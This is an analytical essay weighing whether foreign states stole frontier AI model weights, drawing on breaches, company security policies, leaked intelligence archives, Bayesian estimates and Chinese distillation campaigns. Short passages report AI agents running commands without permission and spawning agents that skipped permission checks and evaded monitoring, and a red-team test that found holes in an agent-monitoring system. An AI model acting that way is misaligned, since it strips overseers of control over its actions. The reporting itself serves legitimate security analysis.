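In early 2023 a hacker broke into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed confidential work. *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) summarises what anonymous sources told The New York Times about the breach. The hacker copied details about the design of OpenAI's technology from the posts, but did not get into the systems where the company builds and keeps its models. Executives told staff at a meeting in April 2023 and also informed the board, but the public did not find out until the newspaper reported the breach in July 2024.

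OpenAI told TechRepublic, which published Jackson's article, that it had identified and fixed the underlying problem. This reply confirms that there was a problem, so the story doesn't depend entirely on unnamed sources.

The intrusion is good evidence that OpenAI protected its internal discussions poorly. According to Fortune, the company did not think the intruder had ties to a foreign government. If that is correct, somebody with far fewer resources than a state read confidential technical discussions. A spy who read the same posts might have learned useful training methods or which employees worked closely with the weights. RAND could have counted that as a successful step towards stealing the weights.

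But the breach is only weak evidence about the security of the weights. OpenAI kept its models on separate systems, which the intruder didn't reach. We don't know whether those systems were well defended, because the intruder may never have tried to get in. A single breach also doesn't show that OpenAI's security was worse than its peers', since Google and Microsoft have suffered serious breaches too. OpenAI judged that no state was involved, but it didn't ask the FBI to investigate, and an intelligence service would have good reason to make its work look like a lone hacker's.

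In July 2026, according to OpenAI, five of its AI agents ran commands on the company's research computers without permission. The episode is only loose evidence about OpenAI's defences against a foreign state, because the agents were already inside OpenAI's systems and a state would have to get in from outside.

### Which attackers the companies plan for

A company has little to gain from writing that a foreign government could steal its most valuable asset, so an admission of this kind deserves more trust than a claim that its security is good. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both published policies that name the attackers they plan for, and both refer to RAND's security levels.

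| Company | Policy in 2024 | Policy in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Planned a standard called ASL-3, meant to protect weights from non-state attackers | Keeps ASL-3 or better; recommends roughly SL4 for more dangerous models, as a goal for the whole industry |
| Google DeepMind | Described five levels of protection, the highest close to RAND's top level | Recommends SL2 with additions for models that could help with serious attacks, and SL3 or SL4 for models that speed up or automate AI research |

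OpenAI has a similar policy, its Preparedness Framework. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, included it in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of 12 companies' policies. The comparison lists protecting weights from unauthorised people among the elements the policies share. Such a general promise is little evidence of whom OpenAI could keep out.

The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, became evidence in the argument over whether AI companies' security was weak. It numbered its security levels from 0 to 4. It labelled level 0 "status quo" and described it as industry-standard controls, such as multifactor authentication, basic limits on access and attack exercises. Level 1 corresponded roughly to the third level in RAND's 2023 interim report.

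Aschenbrenner took the label as an admission that Google DeepMind was at level 0. By his estimate, a company needed about level 1.5 to stop well-resourced terrorists or criminals, level 3 to stop a country like North Korea, and level 4 to have any chance against a leading state's priority operation. A critic read the label the same way in the forum post *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, and was surprised because Google's reputation had suggested it was already around level 2 or 3.

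They may have been right, but Google DeepMind did not explicitly state its own level, and "status quo" could refer to the industry's usual practice. Even if the phrase was an admission about its own security, Aschenbrenner's description of level 0 as "only the most banal and basic measures" is too harsh, because a company with industry-standard controls is no worse than its peers. At level 0, Google DeepMind could not count on stopping a state, and perhaps not a capable criminal gang either, but that would not make the company careless.

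Anthropic's plans from the same year are better evidence, because they describe work that the company still had to finish. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) has kept a list from October 2024 of the security controls it was planning for ASL-3. Anthropic intended to:

- require more than one person to authorise access to the weights, and end permanent high-level access to them;
- set up a structured programme against insider threats;
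- plant decoys, including fake weights, to catch intruders;
- hire outside experts to simulate sophisticated attacks.

Five months earlier, RAND had included reducing access to the weights and running insider-threat programmes among its urgent measures. Anthropic wrote that many of the planned controls were already in place, without saying which. Anthropic's list supports RAND's moderate claim because at least one leading company, which talked about security more than most, was still putting such measures in place in late 2024.

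At that time Anthropic was not yet claiming to meet ASL-3, its own standard for keeping out non-state attackers. When it activated ASL-3 in May 2025, its policy called for evaluating whether the weights were "highly protected against non-state attackers". The policy excluded about ten non-state groups with a state's resources or backing, as well as state operations that targeted the company specifically.

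Eight days before activating ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed what the standard covered. The earlier version explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version also excluded sophisticated insiders with no connection to a state. Anthropic defined a sophisticated insider as someone who had permanent access to systems that process the weights, or could request temporary access, so an employee could count as sophisticated without being a skilled hacker.

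ASL-3 therefore promised less than RAND's SL3, which covers such insiders as well as criminal gangs. Anthropic could still have had defences against attackers it had not promised to stop, so they would not necessarily have succeeded. But by leaving its own trusted staff out of the promise, Anthropic gave outsiders useful information about where it was vulnerable.

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company had committed to pausing development if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time. Anthropic now argued that some commitments made sense only if its competitors matched them, because otherwise it could fall behind less careful companies.

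The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace rare experts in designing new biological or chemical weapons, or that could automate or greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic wrote that it could not unilaterally and unconditionally commit to meeting these recommendations. For models that could automate or speed up AI research, the aim is to keep even groups backed by "top-tier states" from causing a catastrophe with stolen weights. But SL4 is meant to stop only such states' routine operations, so a company could follow Anthropic's recommendation and still be vulnerable to the most serious attacks.

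Anthropic also promised "moonshot" research into unprecedented security against the best-resourced attackers, and announced in April 2026 that it had started. The need for this research suggests that Anthropic could not yet stop such attackers. Anthropic wrote in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals, that it needed to "quickly and dramatically improve" its preparedness in several areas, including protection against theft.

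Anthropic made its plainest admission in a 186-page report on the risks of its models in August 2026, where it wrote that no frontier AI developer, itself included, could meet a security standard that covered sophisticated insiders or states attacking with new chains of zero-days. Its ASL-3 security standard is supposed to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but does not cover those insiders or states, according to a summary on a security blog, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

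Anthropic is in a good position to say this about itself. It knows much less about its competitors' defences, and the statement reflects less badly on Anthropic if they all share the problem. The statement also describes 2026. AI companies were probably no better protected in 2024, but attackers' tools were weaker then, so a company that could not stop a state in 2026 might have had a better chance in 2024. Anthropic expected security to get harder because it was spreading its work across more computing providers with uneven security, and because attackers' abilities were growing faster than defences. But in October 2024 it had already excluded states that targeted it, so it evidently did not count on being able to stop them even then.

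### Outside checks in 2025 and 2026

RAND studied the subject again in 2025, but again didn't inspect any company. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared ways for the government or the industry to make companies adopt better security. Between January and March 2025, they asked 17 people from the government, AI companies and the security industry which protections AI companies found hard to put in place and where the government could help. The answers are useful for designing policy but can't show how secure any company was.

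Mitch and colleagues wrote that former employees had described "a lax approach to safety and security", but their source was Perrigo's 2024 TIME article about the Gladstone report, so they added no new witnesses. They were more original in observing that companies assessed their models differently and used different security standards, and that this probably made protection uneven across the industry. They also reported that Google adopted stronger security after deciding that a version of its Gemini model was getting close to being able to help with damaging cyberattacks.

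A year later, specialists were still asking for a common way to inspect AI companies. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues consulted more than 20 experts from AI companies, governments and other organisations. The experts ranked protocols for auditing AI companies and systems seventh in importance among possible projects, and specifications for top-tier attack exercises second in value for money. The paper discloses that several of its authors work for Irregular, which sells audits and attack exercises to AI companies.

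Without a shared protocol, "audit" can mean very different things. One auditor might check that employees use security keys and that the company deletes old accounts, while another spends months trying to copy the weights. A company could pass the first audit and fail the second. Only a test against attackers with roughly a state's skill and patience would be very informative about the claim of state theft.

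An outside test found weaknesses in one of Anthropic's security controls. According to ai.rud.is, a METR employee spent three weeks in February and March 2026 attacking the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. The tester found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic had fixed by August. The system is meant to catch misbehaving AI rather than foreign spies, so the result doesn't show that anyone could have taken the weights.

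Two incidents in the same risk report provide a little more evidence:

- In April 2026 contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use its models, including one called Mythos Preview. That model was within reach for about two weeks. Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and reported that nobody had reached the weights.
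- One employee's AI agent launched others that skipped permission checks on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic's monitoring did not cover them, and the company noticed only because one of them deleted a large number of jobs.

The contractors got to use a model through a supplier, but a key for using a model doesn't let anyone copy it. Anthropic's separation between using and copying seems to have worked. The second incident is more worrying for weight security, because a thief would take care not to delete anything. However, the gap was in the system that reviews what AI agents do, and Anthropic's ordinary network monitoring might have detected someone copying a very large file.

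Anthropic listed ten controls that protect its weights, including limits on how much data can leave its systems and a rule that two people must approve access. It blacked out its caveats on six of them and did not reveal which six. Publishing the caveats might help attackers, but without them readers can't judge how well most of the controls work.

Outside reviewers with the full text could judge better. Under the July 2026 policy, Anthropic must commission an outside review when a report covers its most capable class of models and omits information readers would need to assess the risk. The trust that helps oversee the company can also ask for a review, but according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the trust had not done so by August. The policy also provides for a roughly annual outside check of whether Anthropic follows its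 own procedures, but that check does not cover whether the procedures would prevent theft.

### A standard that almost every company would fail

RAND and people with very different interests all support the claim that a leading state could defeat an AI company's security. Aschenbrenner, who wanted the government to take charge, pointed out that state hackers regularly got into Microsoft. Anthropic, which wants customers to trust it, admitted that such a state could defeat its own security. Gekker and colleagues wrote that AI companies face threats from states that no single company can address alone.

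But almost every private company would fail this test, so failing it doesn't show that AI companies were unusually careless. Showing that would require comparing them with similar companies, for example by having the same team of skilled testers attack both an AI company and a trading firm. Aschenbrenner's account of missing background checks and careless talk is the most direct public evidence that AI companies would do worse in such a comparison, and the forum intrusion is consistent with it. Both concern OpenAI, and neither measures how well the company guarded its weights.

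Aschenbrenner would probably object to comparing AI companies with ordinary businesses. He thought they were building what would become America's most powerful weapon, and that their security should match a military programme's. By that standard, security good enough for an ordinary business would be a serious failure at an AI company.

Google DeepMind drew a different conclusion about its own models. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) acknowledged that a model able to greatly assist cyberattacks might interest "well-resourced state actors", but recommended only SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. The company argued that automated defences and society's ability to adapt would limit the damage from a theft, so higher security was probably not worth the harm to innovation. It called its recommendations minimums and wrote that its actual security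 may often exceed them. For models that could fully automate AI research, it recommended SL4 despite that harm, but stressed that the whole field would have to adopt it.

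## What follows from the lack of a public case of state weight theft?

By early December 2026, nobody had publicly documented a confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights by a state. This is only weak evidence that no such theft has happened, because spies hide their work and victims often keep quiet. It is stronger evidence against regular theft by states, since a long series of thefts is harder to hide than one. A leading state could probably have got past an AI company's defences in 2024, but that doesn't show that any state did so.

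### The record up to December 2026

In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. More than 100 experts helped to prepare the report, which reviews research on AI risks, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the organisations that reviewed the text. The reviewers could have objected if the finding contradicted public information, but a company that had kept a theft secret would have been very unlikely to disclose it through the review.

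No confirmed case came to light over the following year either. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were highly vulnerable to state hackers. According to Faisal's (2026) summary of that report, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below SL3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made these assessments without access to its internal systems. Faisal's article discusses what might happen if somebody stole the models, but reports no theft. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (2026) also describes the companies as vulnerable without reporting a theft.

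Several known incidents come close to state weight theft, but none qualifies. Weights from Meta and Mistral leaked, but nobody has connected a state to either leak. The intruder at OpenAI in 2023 read employees' discussions but did not reach the models. The former Google engineer took trade secrets about AI, but not weights.

Some people have also claimed that thefts happened but described no specific one. Harris and Harris wrote in 2025 that, according to insiders, states were regularly stealing leading models' weights. A 2025 commentary in War on the Rocks cited their report for the view that Chinese spying "probably" already provided access to weights and architectures. Because their report described no particular theft of weights, the commentary doesn't add a case to the record.

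### RAND's reasons for discounting the public record

RAND anticipated the objection that nobody had seen the attacks it warned about, and argued that publicly known attacks are only a subset of those taking place, especially among the most advanced operations. It wrote that "most APTs persist for years before discovery", where APTs (advanced persistent threats) are well-resourced intruders such as state hacking groups. It added that many of its national security experts said the public had never learned of the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew about. An estimate based only on detected operations would therefore be too low.

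If states carry out 100 operations and the public learns of ten, a count of the public cases will underestimate the total by a factor of ten. The ten are also unlikely to be typical. Clumsy operations get caught more often than careful ones, so the public cases will make states look both less active and less skilled than they are.

The support for the first reason is weaker than it looks because RAND's footnote cites a study of zero-day flaws, not intrusions. The 2017 study covered more than 200 of these flaws, which survived for 6.9 years on average. According to SiliconANGLE's *Rand finds that unknown ‘zero-day’ flaws hang around a long time* (2017), a quarter of them lasted less than 1.51 years and another quarter more than 9.5. These numbers show that a state can keep a method secret for years, but not how long it can stay inside one company's network, because an attacker can use the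 same secret flaw against many victims and get caught by some of them.

The experts' testimony is more directly relevant because they were talking about attacks, but RAND did not report how many experts made the point or how many attacks they had in mind. People who worked for an intelligence service would also know most about their own side's operations, which neither the service nor the victim may have wanted to make public. An AI company is a different sort of victim because it has customers, investors and employees who talk to journalists. At OpenAI, employees or others close to events told the press about the forum intrusion after the company had kept it quiet.

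The argument can also make a claim of theft impossible to disprove, because its supporters can always attribute the lack of a known case to the thieves' skill. A person who reasons this way would believe in the thefts just as firmly after 20 years without a case as after one year. RAND used the argument only to warn that its estimates might be too low, not to assert that anyone had stolen weights. People who say that thefts have already happened rely on it more, and they need to say what evidence would change their minds.

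### How much should the lack of a case change an estimate?

The lack of a public case is some evidence against a theft, but not proof that none happened. *Bayes' rule*, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, can show how much weight to give it. The calculation needs the prior, which is how likely a theft seemed before looking at the public record, and the chance that a theft, if it happened, would still be unconfirmed today. The values used below for both are only illustrative.

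Suppose the prior probability that a state has stolen weights is 30%, and that a theft has an 80% chance of staying unconfirmed. In 100 situations like ours, a state would have stolen weights in 30, and 24 of those thefts would remain unconfirmed. Adding the 70 situations without a theft gives 94 with no confirmed case. The lack of a public case should therefore lower the estimate from 30% to 24/94, or about 26%.

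If a theft has only a 20% chance of staying unconfirmed, six of the 30 remain hidden. There are then 76 situations with no confirmed case, and the estimate falls to 6/76, or about 8%. In general, with a prior *p* and a chance *h* of staying hidden, the new estimate is

*ph* / (*ph* + 1 − *p*)

When *h* is 100%, the estimate is *p*. Somebody who believes that a theft would certainly stay hidden can therefore ignore the missing evidence, but can't count it as support. No value of *h* makes the estimate go up. Treating the lack of traces as a sign of especially skilled Chinese hackers is a mistake, unless there is some other reason to believe they are that skilled.

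The prior often matters more than the update. With *h* at 80%, someone who starts out 80% sure that a theft happened ends at about 76%, and someone who starts at 5% ends at about 4%. These two people will still disagree after looking at the public record, because they disagree about whether states could get the weights, whether the companies could stop them and whether the states wanted to try.

The lack of a public case is stronger evidence against frequent thefts than against a single theft. Suppose there were ten thefts, each with an 80% chance of staying unconfirmed. If the thefts were independent, the chance that all ten stayed unconfirmed would be 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The true figure would be higher, because a service that hides one theft well will probably hide the next. Even so, Harris and Harris would need better evidence to claim that weights are "regularly stolen" than to claim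 that they were stolen once.

### How long do thefts stay hidden?

Past cases help show whether 80% or 20% is more realistic. The table separates operations from the methods attackers used, because methods tend to stay secret longer. Suspicions about some of these secrets became public before anyone confirmed them.

| What stayed hidden | Kind of secret | Roughly how long |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the CIA's hacking tools | Operation | One year |
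| SolarWinds intrusions | Operation | 14 months until detection |
| Intrusion into OpenAI's forum | Operation | About 15 months from the company telling staff to the press report |
| CIA's part-ownership of the Swiss cipher-machine maker Crypto AG | Operation | Nearly 50 years |
| EpMe, an American exploit that Chinese hackers obtained | Method | At least four years |
| Differential cryptanalysis, a way of attacking ciphers | Method | More than ten years |
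| Weakness in the export version of TETRA, a police radio standard | Method | 28 years |

Three of the four operations became public within a year and a half. If thefts of weights followed that pattern, one from 2023 would probably have come out by now. Suppose half of the thefts that are still secret become public every 14 months. A theft from December 2023 would then have about a 17% chance of still being secret in December 2026, which is close to the lower of the two illustrative figures. With no public case by then, a 30% prior probability of a theft that month would fall to about 7%.

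If the halfway point were five years, the same theft would have a 66% chance of staying secret, and the estimate would fall only to 22%. Five years is RAND's median time before an outsider finds a zero-day that an exploit developer knows about. Using that figure for thefts favors RAND's argument, for the reason already given. The choice hardly matters for a theft only six months old, which would have a 74% chance of remaining secret on the shorter assumption and 93% on the longer one.

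The table can't settle the question, because it can only include secrets that came out. In one top-priority operation, the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned the company Crypto AG and weakened the machines it sold to other governments. Journalists had suspected something like this for years before internal histories confirmed it in 2020. An OC5 theft of weights might stay hidden just as long.

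A theft is publicly confirmed only if the company notices it, somebody traces it to a state, and somebody publishes the result. Suppose the chances of these steps are 50%, 70% and 60%, each assuming the previous one has happened. A theft would then have a 21% chance of being publicly confirmed. Governments often stop at tracing the theft, or keep the result secret to protect their sources.

If an AI company's defences are poor, a theft is more likely to succeed and the company is less likely to notice it. The accusations about missing security controls are therefore a reason to think theft is more likely, and also a reason to treat the lack of a public case as weaker evidence against it.

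On balance, the chance that a theft would stay out of public view is closer to 80% than 20% for a theft by a careful intelligence service, and for almost any theft in the past year. It might be 20% for an old theft by criminals, or by a company that offered the stolen model for sale. The lack of a public case should therefore slightly lower most people's estimates of the chance that a state has stolen weights, and should lower their estimates for 2023 and 2024 further as the years pass without one. But each new model is a new target, so the chance that a state has stolen some model's weights need not fall over time.

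### What leaked archives revealed

Outsiders can sometimes learn about secret hacking without a victim coming forward. Three large leaks from the attackers' side let them compare earlier suspicions with internal documents.

In 2013 Edward Snowden gave journalists a large collection of classified files, including the budget that counted 231 cyber operations. The files supported some suspicions that had been hard to prove. In 2007 two Microsoft cryptographers had shown that an official American standard for generating random numbers could contain a backdoor, and press reports based on the files indicated that the NSA had deliberately weakened such a standard. The files also showed the agency's limits. In a presentation on Tor, a network that hides its users' locations, the NSA admitted that it would never be able to identify all Tor users all the time. RAND describes the agency's record with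 intentional backdoors as a "mixed success rate".

WikiLeaks began publishing the CIA's hacking tools in March 2017 under the name Vault 7. As RAND recounts, the Washington Post reported that the agency had ways into iPhones and Android phones, the main desktop operating systems, several makes of router and the leading web browsers. The leak was strong evidence that an agency could hold this many working attacks at once.

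How the CIA lost its tools is even more relevant to weights. An internal inquiry, which Senator Ron Wyden released in redacted form in 2020, found that an employee had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data in 2016. The agency didn't realise until WikiLeaks announced it about a year later. The inquiry concluded that if the thief had given the files to a foreign state instead of publishing them, the CIA might still not know. This is one of the best public examples for RAND's argument, since it shows that a spy agency could have lost a file the size of a frontier model without noticing. However, the thief was an insider with access to the system, and the upper figure reflects how little the agency could reconstruct afterwards.

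The third archive came from i-Soon, a Chinese company that hacked foreign targets for the police and intelligence services. Somebody posted hundreds of its internal files online in February 2024. According to the Washington Post, one spreadsheet listed data from 80 foreign targets, including three terabytes of call records from a South Korean telecoms company. If the entry was accurate, an ordinary contractor took about as much data from a large company as a frontier model's weights would contain. An intruder can collect call records over months as they arrive, and a contractor may exaggerate to win customers. Even so, the case weakens the argument that size alone would protect model weights.

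The i-Soon files also make Chinese hacking look less formidable in other ways, and suggest that not every operation is carefully planned. Employees complained about their pay, and the company had to search for buyers. US prosecutors, who charged eight of its employees in March 2025, said the company asked its government clients for roughly $10,000 to $75,000 for each email account it broke into.

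All three leaks mostly contain material from before frontier models became a target, so they can't show whether a state has stolen weights. They do show that leaks can provide evidence for or against claims about secret operations. If a similar archive from a Chinese intelligence service covered 2023 to 2026, listed its targets in the technology industry and contained nothing about weights, people who believe that states regularly steal weights ought to lower their estimates considerably.

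### Can Chinese models show whether a theft happened?

Another way to detect a theft is to look for its results. In 2024 a security official at an AI company reportedly argued that China had not stolen the company's work, because no Chinese model resembled it. The Harris brothers told The Washington Times that thieves would not publicly display what they took.

The official's inference holds only if a thief would use the weights in public, in a form that outsiders would recognise, and soon enough for them to have noticed by now. An intelligence service could instead study a stolen model for weaknesses, or run it on its own computers to find flaws in foreign software. The Cipher Brief opinion piece *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that the main danger is the theft of unreleased models, and that such models could strengthen China's military.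 Outsiders might not recognise even a public copy of an unreleased model, because they would have nothing to compare it with.

The official could have learned little from the absence of a matching Chinese model. Suppose that in early 2024 the chance of seeing no such model was 90% if weights had been stolen and 95% if they had not. By Bayes' rule, a 30% prior probability of theft would fall only to about 29%. The Harris brothers were therefore right that the official's reasoning was poor.

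But their reply, that thieves hide what they steal, works best for spies. A company that obtained a rival's weights would want to earn money from them, and would probably release something that performed suspiciously well. In the same interview, Edouard Harris said that American work was "being stolen on a routine basis". A year later, the brothers advised readers to assume that China's government had passed every American algorithmic secret to its leading AI firms. If the firms were receiving all this, their products should show it. The more widely the stolen work has supposedly spread inside China, the less convincingly secrecy explains the lack of visible results.

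The official's premise also holds up less well now. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that researchers think China's embrace of models with public weights is closing the gap with the United States. The Cipher Brief cites expert estimates that Chinese AI was only seven to ten months behind. Chinese companies could have caught up this far without theft, since they employ strong researchers, read published American work and learn from freely available models, though by the official's logic their progress might be a sign of it. They have also copied American models without needing to steal their weights, and there is now much better public evidence for this than for any weight theft.

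### Copying models by asking them questions

In 2024 RAND gave low scores to distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. It scored 1 for amateurs and individual professionals, 2 for the attacker categories OC3 and OC4 (a 20 to 40% chance of success), and 3 for OC5 (40 to 60%). RAND said these scores were liable to change very rapidly.

According to Just Security, Microsoft's researchers noticed as early as 2024 that people allegedly linked to the Chinese company DeepSeek were taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, which lets customers' software send questions to a model. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" of distillation. Further disclosures in February 2026 described distillation on an industrial scale.

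In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) formally accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies wrote that distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". A billion tokens of English text would fill about four gigabytes, far less than the weights of the models that produced it.

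According to the advisory, the companies got access through ordinary APIs, cloud providers and services that pass on requests to many different models and hide who sent them. A grey market of intermediaries, known as "transfer stations", helped them get round the American companies' ban on customers in China. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. When one route failed, software automatically switched to another. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, also mentions buying other people's conversations with the models, which is even harder to block.

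These methods defeat one of the defences that RAND listed for SL3, a limit on how many requests anyone can make with the same credentials. The limit doesn't stop someone who spreads requests across thousands of accounts. Better security for the weights would not have helped either, because distillation "does not require access to the model's weights", according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank.

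These campaigns don't necessarily prove RAND's scores wrong. RAND defined distillation as replicating a model's functionality, while the agencies mostly describe companies improving their own models at particular skills, such as coding or legal work. A company could gain a great deal this way without reproducing Claude. The scores also apply to single operations, and the advisory names companies that succeeded without counting failed attempts. But distillation clearly became more useful after 2024, and RAND's warning that its score could change fast has held up better than the score. Later models wrote out long chains of reasoning before answering, which gave other developers better training material, and the agencies list extracting this reasoning among the advanced tactics.

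The advisory states that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which OpenAI and Anthropic released in August and September 2025. DeepSeek's later updates to R1 and V3 may explain part of the mismatch, but both American models still fall outside the period the agencies gave. The advisory's list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI has published for anyone to download. These oddities don't refute the main accusation, but they are a reason not to treat every line of the advisory as established.

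China rejects the US description of distillation, and its officials have reportedly defended it as a standard technique. Martindale reports that China also threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain its AI models. The Chinese reply is partly right, since the three agencies call distillation "a legitimate and useful technique" and American companies use it to make smaller versions of their own models. The US complaint is about false identities, evasion of regional bans and breaches of the terms of use. Buying answers through an intermediary in breach of a contract differs from breaking into a server, even if both help a competitor.

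It is less clear how much the Chinese companies gained. The agencies described distillation as central to the companies' work, but Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, called it "part of the reason" for the rapid progress of Chinese models, according to Just Security.

In the best-documented copying of American models, companies rather than spies collected the models' answers without taking their weights. The advisory says the Chinese government was "likely" aware of this, which is a weaker claim than saying the government ordered it. The copying is useful evidence for the intent claim because it shows that Chinese developers wanted American models' abilities enough to go to considerable trouble. It does not support the occurrence claim about weights.

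If anything, the distillation campaigns are slight evidence against state theft of weights. A company that held the weights of Claude or GPT could run the model on its own computers and generate as much training data as it liked, without intermediaries, shared subscriptions or software to get around account blocks. The six companies therefore probably did not have the weights of the models they were distilling. China's intelligence services could still have the weights and be keeping them from the companies, but that would not fit the claim that the state regularly steals American models and hands them to its leading firms.

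## Were the claims inflated by interest or by repetition?

With no confirmed theft on record, the 2024 warnings depended heavily on the judgment of people, some of whom stood to gain if readers believed them. Their interests don't prove that they exaggerated. Comparing the two reports with earlier cyberattack warnings that critics thought overblown is a better test, and RAND's report does fairly well in it, while Gladstone's does much less well. Later writers repeated both reports, sometimes in stronger words, and rarely added evidence of their own.

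### Who paid for the reports, and who could gain

RAND wrote that gifts from its supporters paid for its work on model weights, but did not name the donors. One large donor at the time was Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*, and $10.5 million that October, according to Open Philanthropy. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, could decide how to spend both gifts, and he put part of each into research on emerging technology and security. The weights report would fit that description, but neither grant announcement mentions it, so the gifts may not have paid for any of it.

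Moskovitz also owned part of Anthropic. His stake had reportedly grown to about $500 million by 2025, when he moved it to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. Even if his money paid for the report, it is hard to say which way the stake would have pushed RAND. An investor in Anthropic has no obvious reason to publicize that such companies can't protect their main asset, but he might welcome strict security rules that only large companies can afford.

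In September 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny that RAND had "personal and financial connections" to Anthropic and OpenAI. Cruz correctly put Open Philanthropy's gifts at $16 million but wrongly called it "the charitable arm of these AI companies". Its money came mainly from one investor. Cruz also wrote that Matheny was one of five members of the trust that helps oversee Anthropic, but he cited a September 2023 announcement, which can't show that Matheny was still a member a year later. Matheny's membership in 2023 is still relevant because he co-wrote RAND's interim report that year. He is not an author of the final report, though RAND thanked him among the people who helped with editing, reviewing and strategic thinking.

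Cruz's letter was mostly about RAND's part in a White House order on AI and his view that the government was censoring social media. He did not accuse RAND of exaggerating the danger to weights, but he did point out that the order matched all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, a RAND official and co-author of the weights report, had given Congress. *Certified Safe*, a 2024 proposal for regulating AI, lists Matheny and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic among public supporters of requiring companies to get a regulator's approval for their most powerful models. Some of the people behind RAND's work therefore wanted particular policies, even though the report took no position on which models need which protection.

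Dan Lahav had the clearest commercial interest. His company, now called Irregular, sells exercises in which an outside team attacks a client's systems as a real intruder would. RAND included hiring such teams among its urgent measures for AI companies, and for SL3 it asked for an elite team with "substantial funding". But RAND printed Lahav's affiliation, and the other five authors worked at RAND. Security specialists commonly give the same advice whether or not they sell the service. A reader who distrusts this recommendation could ignore it and lose little of the report.

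Gladstone depended more directly on official concern about AI. Its founders set it up to write reports like this one and brief government officials, according to GZERO Media. Officials who worry about AI are more likely to hire such a firm, and a firm of four people can't easily afford to lose a customer. Mark Beall, one of the report's three authors, was still Gladstone's chief executive in January 2024. VentureBeat's *Money and politics continue to merge in AI safety* reports on his move to a new super PAC, a political fund that can raise unlimited sums. His move reveals little about whether he exaggerated. A report that calls for AI laws helps someone campaigning for them, but a person who sincerely believed the report might well campaign for them too.

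The people RAND and Gladstone interviewed also had interests, which could have led them to exaggerate security problems or play them down. A security chief who says his company's defences are poor is criticising his own work and could embarrass his employer, but he may also want a larger budget, which an alarming report from RAND would help him get. Most of Gladstone's insiders were probably not responsible for security, so they had less reason to defend it. At least one wanted the government to take over frontier AI research, which would be easier to justify if the companies' security was bad.

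### Why an interest is a reason to check

People who earn a living from computer security are often the ones who know most about it, and excluding their testimony would leave hardly any competent witnesses. The test is whether a person would have made the claim even if it were false.

A speaker's interest can make a statement nearly worthless as evidence for a claim, but it doesn't make the statement evidence against the claim. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that an AI company's security is weak, and a firm that sells security then says it is. If the firm would say so to every possible customer, the reader should stay at 50%. If the firm would always say so when it was true, and 80% of the time when it was false, the reader's estimate should rise to 1/(1 + 0.8), or about 56%.

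Independent checks can restore some of the lost value. RAND's report names two peer reviewers, Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and Michael Vermeer of RAND. It also includes disagreements among its experts, including the view that SL3 would be enough to stop every attacker. A report meant only to frighten readers would have left that view out, because if it is right, nobody needs the expensive protections at SL4 and SL5.

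These safeguards had limits. Only one of the two reviewers worked outside RAND, and the people RAND thanked for help with editing, reviewing and strategy included Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. Readers in 2024 also had no list of donors to check. In a 2026 study, RAND pointed to a public list and wrote that donors "have no influence over research". Outsiders can't confirm this directly, but they can use the list to look for conflicts of interest.

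Gladstone's clearest safeguards date from 2025, when Harris and Harris conceded that companies had improved and printed a former employee's objection to one of their claims. The State Department's disclaimer on the 2024 report helped readers by identifying whose views the report expressed, but it did not mean anybody had checked the interviews.

Jeremie and Edouard Harris were already worried about AI and national security in 2020, before they founded Gladstone, so they are unlikely to have invented the danger to win contracts. However, people who start a business out of real concern about a danger can still come to exaggerate it.

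### How people exaggerated earlier cyber threats

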